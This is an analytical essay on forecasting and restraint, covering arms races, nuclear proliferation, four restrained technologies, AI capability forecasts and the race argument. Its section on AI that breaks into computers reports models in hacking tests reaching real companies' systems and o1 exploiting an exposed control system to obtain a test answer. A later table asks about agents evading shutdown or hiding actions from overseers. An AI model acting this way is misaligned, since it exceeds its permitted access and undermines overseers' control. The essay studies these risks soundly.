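Later counts did not support Wallace's 82%, but Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If arms races made no difference, about two of the twelve wars in Diehl's count would still have followed an arms race. Three did, and one extra war is too few to show an effect. In Sample's larger count, about six wars would have followed arms races by chance, but fourteen did. A gap that big would arise by luck about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were followed within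 five years by war between the same countries.

All three studies start from disputes, so they miss any arms race that deterred one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) instead started with pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993 and identified their arms races whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, and found no sign of deterrence.

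The link between arms races and war might still not be causal. Countries that expect to fight have reason to arm, so hostility could produce both the weapons and the war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample, 1998) found a strong link after allowing for the issue at stake, the countries' past disputes and the balance of power between them. Adjustments like these can't account for every hidden cause, such as a government's private decision to go to war in two years.

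The answer also depends on the period. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample found that build-ups among major powers stopped leading to escalation after the Second World War. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 postwar years and found no short-run effect of military spending on conflict. A 12% rise in a country's spending was associated with a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later, although among autocracies the chance rose slightly. They measured countries' spending rather than whether rivals were racing, and most of the conflicts in their data are civil wars.

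In 1900, a forecaster would have been about right to say that an arms race made a dispute between great powers two or three times as likely to end in war. But predicting war whenever a dispute involved an arms race, and only then, would have been wrong for roughly three in four of those disputes and would have missed more than half of the wars. By 1960, the link between arms races and war no longer held for the great powers.

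### Snow's certainty and Kennedy's fear

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, forecast that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. He argued that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in perhaps six years, and that many small risks would add up. If enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. Snow called this a statistical truth. He thought that restricting nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, carried a finite risk, and that failing to restrict them meant "a certainty of disaster".

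The economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody in 1960 seemed to find the forecast extravagant. By the time he spoke, 45 years had passed since the ten-year forecast, and no nuclear weapon had been used in war during that time.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so one could argue that Snow's condition was never met. But Snow saw a test ban as a token first step towards restricting the weapons themselves, and the superpowers went on to build thousands more. Because he presented his forecast as certain, it would have received a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If he had put the probability at 60%, the score would have been 0.36.

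President John F. Kennedy was more careful. The Medford Mail Tribune (1963), an Oregon newspaper, reported his fear that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He had recently received a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel probably had some by the end of the decade, and India exploded a device in 1974. South Africa later built a few bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

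Duck of Minerva (2012), a political science blog, counted nine nuclear states 37 years after Kennedy's later date. Like many people, its writer quoted Kennedy's forecast without the condition. Kennedy's pessimism was normal for such forecasts. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts of nuclear proliferation made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found persistent errors, mostly because the forecasts were too pessimistic.

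### Bad reasoning, useful warnings or luck

The forecasters made at least one mistake, which was to infer what states would do from what they could do. American intelligence analysts focused on which countries could build a nuclear bomb and paid less attention to which wanted one. West Germany and Japan had the engineers to build one, but American protection was an acceptable substitute.

Schelling describes a different mistake, about whether nuclear weapons would be used. In 1950 American and South Korean troops were trapped around the port of Pusan, and the British prime minister flew to Washington to plead with President Truman not to use nuclear weapons. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that they had to remove the taboo on using them. President Eisenhower approved a document under which nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions,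 and said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet". Neither he nor any of the successors Schelling discusses used them.

Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint, because the opponents in these cases had no nuclear weapons, though some had a Soviet ally that did. Schelling attributes much of it to a convention that grew stronger with every year that nobody used the weapons. In 1964 President Johnson cited "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear attack as a reason that breaking the record would be a grave political decision. The Soviet Union later lost a war in Afghanistan, and Schelling could recall no public discussion of whether it might use a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat. A model of the arms race with fixed payoffs would not have predicted this, because the consequences for a country that used a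 bomb kept getting worse, although the bombs were no less effective.

The warnings probably helped too, because they influenced American policy. In November 1964, two weeks after China's first test, President Johnson announced a committee of prominent statesmen on the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In the 1970s American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, which is good evidence that worried governments could change the outcome. The 1963 test ban deserves less credit, because it still allowed underground tests, and India's 1974 explosion was underground.

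Luck is the hardest explanation to assess. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between one in three and even", according to NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Nobody can check his estimate, and it may have been too high. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Schelling says the United States finally learned that year how securely it had to guard its warheads, so precautions were reducing the danger even though luck also played a part.

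Luck explains the failure of Snow's forecast better than the failure of Kennedy's. The number of nuclear states depends on separate decisions in dozens of countries, so it would take a long run of coincidences to get nine instead of 25. But one faulty switch could have ended the period without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident. Kennedy's forecast therefore failed mostly because governments had reasons not to build nuclear weapons and other governments gave them more. Snow may have been badly wrong that a nuclear explosion was certain but still roughly right that the danger was large.

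### Four technologies that people held back

States still built nuclear weapons, even if fewer did so than Kennedy feared. Other technologies have faced broader bans or limits, and the details differ a good deal:

| | Advantage given up | Substitutes | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloning people** | Small, and decades away | IVF, donated eggs and sperm | A genetic test, if anyone suspects a clone |
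| **Biological weapons** | Uncertain, since they are slow and hard to control | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very weak, as the treaty has no inspectors |
| **Nuclear tests** | Large for a new nuclear state, smaller for an old one | Underground tests, later computer simulation | Fallout and seismic waves |
| **Ozone-depleting chemicals** | Modest | Other coolants and propellants | Air samples and trade records |

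Human cloning may have been harder than determinists assume when they say it has been feasible for a generation. Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996, and in 2018 a Chinese team got two live monkeys from 79 cloned embryos. Few doctors would accept such odds with human mothers and babies. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United Nations declaration against it is not binding, and a private clinic could try it in secret. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly edited. A court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not race to copy him.

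Biological weapons are the clearest case of cheating. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention.

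In this case the United States gave up germ weapons while the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them. The deception did the United States little harm because the Soviet Union gained so little from it. If germ weapons had offered a way to win a war, the secret programme could have been a disaster for the United States, and suspicion alone might have led American leaders to restart their own.

The nuclear powers limited their tests in stages, each covering the tests they could verify. Planes could collect fallout from atmospheric tests thousands of kilometres away. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because seismometers could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes and the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, according to the Council for a Livable World. Governments signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, when detection had improved and the United States had data from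 more than a thousand tests to use in computer models. The US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999 and it has not come into force, but between 1999 and 2024 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

The most successful restraint was on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in old refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Chemists warned about them in 1974, and countries agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, opposed regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid for poorer ones to switch. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China,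 and emissions soon fell.

### Whether a large advantage defeats restraint

All four cases are compatible with the Mechanize founders' rule that restraint fails when the advantage is large, quick and irreplaceable, but they hardly test it. In each case the advantage was small or slow, or a substitute was available, so the rule implies only that restraint was possible. The Soviet germ programme also shows that a small advantage does not guarantee restraint, because a state may cheat for a weapon it barely needs.

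The four cases fit almost as well with another rule, that restraint holds when cheats expect to be caught. Monitoring was good for CFCs and atmospheric nuclear tests, where restraint mostly worked, and poor for biological weapons, where a superpower cheated for two decades. Cloning fits less well, because it is easy to hide and yet hardly anyone seems to have tried it. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of a small advantage and a good substitute.

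Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the rule. It accounts well for the decisions of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to build them, but less well for decisions about using them. At Pusan, a nuclear attack might have given the defenders a quick advantage they badly needed, although the successful landing at Inchon rescued them before anyone had to decide. Over the following decades, leaders repeatedly accepted stalemate or defeat rather than use nuclear weapons. The political damage from using them explains this well, but a rule that takes such damage into account only after the event is open to Drago's objection that nothing could refute it.

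This contrast suggests that competition may determine whether people build a technology but not how they use it. It is evidence for the claim about building and against any simple version of the claim about caution.

### How AI compares

AI shares some features with each of these cases but also differs from all of them. A few companies train the most capable models, much as a few companies made most CFCs, so inspectors enforcing a treaty would have few producers to monitor. But CFC makers had a replacement to sell, and nobody has one for AI systems that can do most jobs.

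Checking compliance with limits on AI development would resemble checking for nuclear tests before 1963. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Outsiders would find it harder to tell what the computers are training, just as a distant seismometer could not always distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. A copy of a finished model fits on a few hard drives, so looking for one would be more like looking for a secret germ laboratory.

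AI also earns its developers money long before it is finished. A half-built bomb is useless as a weapon and a cloned embryo earns nothing, but each new generation of AI brings in customers and investment. A company that holds back loses income this year, as well as whatever it might have gained by finishing first. In this respect, restraint is harder with AI than in any of the four earlier cases.

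The convention against using nuclear weapons was also easier to keep because everybody could see where the line was. Schelling notes that by the end of the 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest ordinary bombs, yet people still treated them as a different kind of thing. American arms controllers dismissed a plan to make electricity by exploding tiny hydrogen bombs underground, because they did not want anyone to get used to nuclear explosions. AI has no such obvious line, because each model is usually somewhat better than the last. Governments could agree on a line, such as a ban on AI that designs its successor without human supervision, but they would have to invent it and persuade everyone to respect it.

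The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers agreed to limit their battleships, is a closer precedent for pacing. Admirals thought that battleships decided wars, so the advantage at stake was large. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. While they were in force, the navies competed in building cruisers. Because a battleship takes years to build in a dockyard, each side could see what the others were doing, and nobody could gain a quick advantage by cheating. The treaty shows that rivals can maintain limits for more than a decade on a weapon they value highly, at least when cheating is slow.

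Researchers would need cases where the advantage was large, quick and without substitute to establish whether the rule holds. Decisions about whether to build nuclear weapons come closest, especially in countries that faced a nuclear rival and had no nuclear ally to protect them. Pakistan built a bomb under roughly those conditions. Egypt, whose neighbour Israel had nuclear weapons, instead ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981. A study of all such countries would show how often countries hold back despite a strong incentive to build. Researchers would have to rate each country's incentive from documents written before the decision.

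## How forecasts of AI trends compare with forecasts of particular events

Forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner than forecasts about nuclear war. A prediction of how well the best model will do on a test next December can be checked that month, and forecasters have now made enough predictions of this kind for others to assess their accuracy. If some people can tell where AI is heading without knowing what will happen on the way, forecasts of direction should have been more accurate than forecasts of events.

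Forecasts of AI trends have been more accurate than forecasts of particular events, partly because trends are easier to forecast. "AI will keep improving" has been a safe forecast for more than a decade, but it gives a government or an investor very little to act on. A trend forecast becomes useful once it includes the speed of change, which forecasters have often gotten badly wrong.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

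In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers can predict how good a larger model will be overall but not which particular things it will be able to do.

Their overall measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. As developers add computing power *C*, loss *L* falls along a power law:

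$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated that α was about 0.05 for language models, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. The data fit this curve closely over several orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues think this regularity encourages companies to build large models, because investors can be fairly sure that a bigger model will be better.

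Individual abilities looked much less regular. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion was correct 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season.

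Some of the suddenness came from the way researchers marked the tests, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo pointed out in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A test of addition usually gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Suppose the answer has four digits and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁴. If *p* rises from 0.32 to 0.53 to 0.95, that chance rises from 1% to 8% to 81%. Someone who counted correct digits instead would have seen a much steadier improvement.

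This makes sudden abilities less mysterious, but it helps a forecaster only if someone chooses the right partial measure in advance. Large jumps still happen. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, in early 2026. Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose much more steadily, from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026, close to its usual pace.

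### A trend that changed speed

Even the smooth trend has sped up. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, finds that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

A forecaster who extended the slower trend in June 2024, when the best score on Epoch's index was 130, would have expected 144 by November 2026 and 174 in late 2031. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, so the forecast would have been right about the direction but five years too late. (Nobody could have made exactly this forecast, since Epoch had not yet created the index.) To do better, the forecaster would have had to foresee that reasoning models would work, and Popper thought nobody could predict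 that kind of discovery.

A forecaster who extended the faster trend from the first reasoning models would have done much better, predicting a score of about 167. The seven-point error equals about half a year of progress.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

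This trend accelerated too. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three to four months. But the test no longer measures the most capable models precisely. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 hours to more than 60.

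The apparent speed of progress also depends on how reliable a model has to be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. The intervals are so wide that this difference could be due to chance.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of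 AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

Measures of paid work are also mixed. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the new model and between 18% and 21% for three other models, so about half of the year's rise came with one release. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

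In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the tasks researchers at AI companies give to AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate based on test scores would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap, but not all, comes from how task length is defined. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster.

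*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way a thermometer does. For example, it is unclear whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as large an improvement as going from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks. A forecast that AI will "improve exponentially" is therefore incomplete until the forecaster names the measure.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed

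Several forecasters recorded numerical predictions before the outcomes were known. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company's AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent, all in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 in January of that year and reviewed them seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's early results, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a later round.

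| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Cotra: longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February |
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026: longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
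| Experts on the panel, 2025: AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | 60% chance | The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

All these forecasters correctly expected AI to improve, but their errors about its speed went in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on the coding test, while Cotra and the panel underestimated progress on time horizons. Cotra knew that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours and raised the forecast to 24 because progress might be speeding up. By March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours, well above the original 80th percentile of 40. The panel's forecast for December had nearly come true before the survey closed.

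The forecast about mathematics is harder to judge. The experts gave a 60% chance that the event would happen by 2040, and it did, which gives them a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if that 60% were spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance of its happening by the end of 2026 would have been only about 5%.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record of forecasting particular events. It makes predictions for the following year and later grades them itself. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 did not. Forecasts of direction nearly always come true, but a 48% hit rate could still be excellent if the predictions were bold. Judging that would require a probability for each prediction or a rival forecaster's answers to the same questions, and neither is available.

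### Marking AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. On one coding test, for example, the scenario predicted a rise of 13 points and the best model gained 2.5, about a fifth of the predicted pace. The group judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

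The overall figure of 65% depends on debatable choices. Averaging the individual predictions would give 75%, but the graders averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. They also found an error in a graph they had published. Time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model. A strict judge would use the 66% figure, because the published graph was the only one readers had.

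The graders' verdict on the unnumbered predictions is somewhat suspect. They admit that one, about training models to follow a written list of rules, was already true when they published it. The scenario also overstated its leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The graders now estimate that the leading American companies are within two months of one another. Such close competition can be especially dangerous in the models of Stafford and colleagues and of Armstrong and colleagues.

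At 65% of the predicted pace, the main events that the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would happen at the end of that year. They would come about 32 months after publication instead of 21 (21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32). By the same arithmetic, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The graders thought even this was slightly too early, because they expected spending on computing power to grow more slowly.

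By November the *AI 2027* scenario no longer looked too fast. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI 2027* had forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

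The match between the two figures of 1.9 is less impressive than it looks, because the scenario's figure measures the speed of research, while METR's measures the growth of test scores, which could rise faster for reasons other than faster research. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

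Even the starting point of a forecast can be uncertain. One of the scenario's authors, responding to an outside grading on the blog Second Thoughts, explained that research speed-up had received a low mark mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up already was in early 2025, and less because of its growth since then.

The group's dates have also moved a good deal. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved theirs later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a date that moves by a year or two within months is not precise enough to plan around. A reader in early 2026 would have learned more from the range of dates the group considered plausible.

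### Whether experts or superforecasters do better

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores on this question would be 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. More generally, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that AI experts have done better than superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

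In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly half that, or 40%. Under the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance to dates before 2039.

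Panellists who have recently been too cautious may be too cautious again. But the work that models still do badly, such as choosing what to investigate, may improve more slowly than the work that automatic tests can mark. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* predicts that the trends will roughly hold but says nobody can tell where along them general AI will arrive. A forecaster can therefore be right about the trend and still not know the date of the event. Suppose general AI arrives when the best score on Epoch's index reaches some unknown level between 180 and 220. If the score rises 14 points a year from November 2026, it will reach 180 after about five months and 220 after more than three years. At 6 points a year, it will take nearly eight years to reach 220.

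*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slowly changing subjects, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with.

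This is only limited encouragement for people who forecast AI decades ahead. A nuclear weapons programme takes years, and the countries capable of one are fairly well known, but a model that nobody outside a company has seen can make an AI forecast out of date within weeks. The study also shows that skill on one subject does not necessarily carry over to another, even within world politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, a claim that should be easier to check. By mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten judged the best AI and human forecasters too close to separate, and expected the matter to be settled within a year or two. Its writer also asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with monitoring of data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The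 writer did not accept these figures, because nobody has tested AI forecasters on questions like this. Hope for such a treaty may have influenced that judgement, but the reason is a good one, and it applies equally to human forecasters who estimate the chance of extinction.

### Warnings about AI that breaks into computers

Several AI models entered other organisations' computers in 2026 while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic described four cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. A separate incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR has investigated how those agents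 behaved, reasoned and worked together.

People had warned of this kind of harm with varying precision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described machines that damage their surroundings while pursuing a task, or earn a reward without doing what their designers wanted. It did not say when this would happen or mention attacks on outside companies. *AI 2027* was more specific. In its account of late 2025, the training that teaches an agent to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. It forecast this ability, but did not predict that developers would lose control of their own hacking tests.

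OpenAI reported the closest precedent in September 2024. Its o1 model was taking a hacking test when the computer it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model searched the network, found that the testers had left a control system exposed, and used it to get the answer. Nobody outside was harmed. Anyone who read the report could have predicted that a more capable model would someday use a similar mistake to reach computers outside the test, but it would have been much harder to predict that this would happen to several companies in the same year.

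After an incident, it is easy to find an old warning that seems to fit, and people tend to forget the warnings that did not come true. Second Thoughts quotes one admission that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". To decide how much credit a warning deserves, one has to ask how likely the event was on some rival view. If *A* and *B* are two views of AI and *E* is the event, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

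Suppose *A* is the view that capable agents tend to overstep their limits, and *B* is the view that AI is ordinary software with ordinary faults. "Some AI system will cause some harm in 2026" might have a 99% chance on *A* and 97% on *B*, so it would hardly favour either view if it came true. If an event with a 30% chance on *A* and 5% on *B* happened, the odds of *A* against *B* would rise sixfold, which is good evidence for *A* even though the event was unlikely on *A* too.

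Most of what happened in 2026 was fairly likely on both views, because engineers often connect things to the internet by mistake and a program built to break into computers will break into whatever it can reach. The models' reasoning is more informative. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. People who expected agents to overstep their limits had predicted something like this behavior, which is harder to explain as an ordinary software fault.

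The incidents are weaker evidence for the more frightening warning that an AI will hide its aims until it can win. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. This is only slightly reassuring, because a model that believes it is in a simulation and doing what its testers asked has no obvious reason to conceal anything.

### Questions that would test the claim about outcome

People who foresaw rapid progress often treat it as support for their fears about where it will end. The inference is partly sound. Someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence this century is the product of two others:

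$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{built})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{built})$$

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century. If somebody does, one expects a catastrophe with probability 10% and the other with probability 0.5%, so their overall estimates of the risk are 5% and 0.25%. After seeing the progress of 2026, both raise the first probability from 50% to 90%, and their overall estimates become 9% and 0.45%. Both estimates have nearly doubled, but one is still twenty times the other. A better record of forecasting AI test scores would not show which forecaster was right about the second probability. Progress could also affect that probability, if it left less time for safety research, but the forecasters would have to estimate that effect separately.

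The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-range questions in its tournament and found no clear link between how accurate participants had been and how much existential risk they expected. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* examines a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It rates his revenue forecast as well behind, since he predicted roughly $100 billion a year and the actual figure is no more than about $60 billion. His boldest forecasts, of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, can't be graded yet.

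Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, which also has no reference class. But the pessimists' theory does make some earlier events more likely than its rivals do, and forecasters could give probabilities for these now. Each question needs a deadline, such as the end of 2027, and a judge whom both sides accept:

| Question | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Will an AI agent keep a copy of itself running for 30 days on computers that its developer cannot shut down? | Whether people can still correct an AI that misbehaves |
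| Will independent investigators find that a leading model hid a harmful action from its overseers in ordinary use? | Whether models conceal their aims outside staged tests |
| After a developer announces that it has fixed a kind of misbehaviour, will outside testers find it again in the next model? | Whether repairs last as models become more capable |
| Will an official inquiry blame at least 100 deaths on an AI system acting against its developer's instructions? | Whether accidents are becoming more severe |

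We could learn a lot from a few such questions. Suppose a pessimist gives each of ten independent events a 30% chance and an optimist gives each 5%. Each event that happens favours the pessimist by six to one. If none of the ten happens, that favours the optimist by (0.95/0.70)¹⁰, or about 21 to one. Real events would probably not be fully independent, since better monitoring could prevent several at once, so the evidence would be weaker. Forecasters should also give separate probabilities in case companies slow down.

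Some recent warnings would be worth scoring if they had a little more detail. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Like Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents, Christiano's has a deadline but no probability. A reader who takes "reasonable" to mean 5% will judge it very differently in May 2027 from one who takes it to mean 40%.

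Answering the second and third questions in the table also depends on what companies let outsiders see. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report and describe the kind of evidence in general terms, but readers still could not check the conclusions. Anyone judging these questions would need the right to publish enough of their findings for both sides to accept the answer.

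## Whether AI companies and governments have behaved as the race argument predicts

AI companies can keep their test results secret, but the models they release and the safety promises they publish are visible to everyone, so their conduct offers another way to test the race argument. If race dynamics are as strong as many people believe, no leading company will slow down while its rivals carry on, companies will weaken their safety promises once these become burdensome, and competitors will sign only unenforceable agreements.

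Executives' statements are weaker evidence of restraint than their companies' promises, and promises are weaker evidence than actions. An executive loses almost nothing by praising caution. A company risks something by making a promise only if somebody would notice and punish a breach. A company that delays a model loses time and probably money, so delays are the best evidence of restraint.

### The pause that no company took

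In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No major developer agreed to pause, and within a year Google and Anthropic had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

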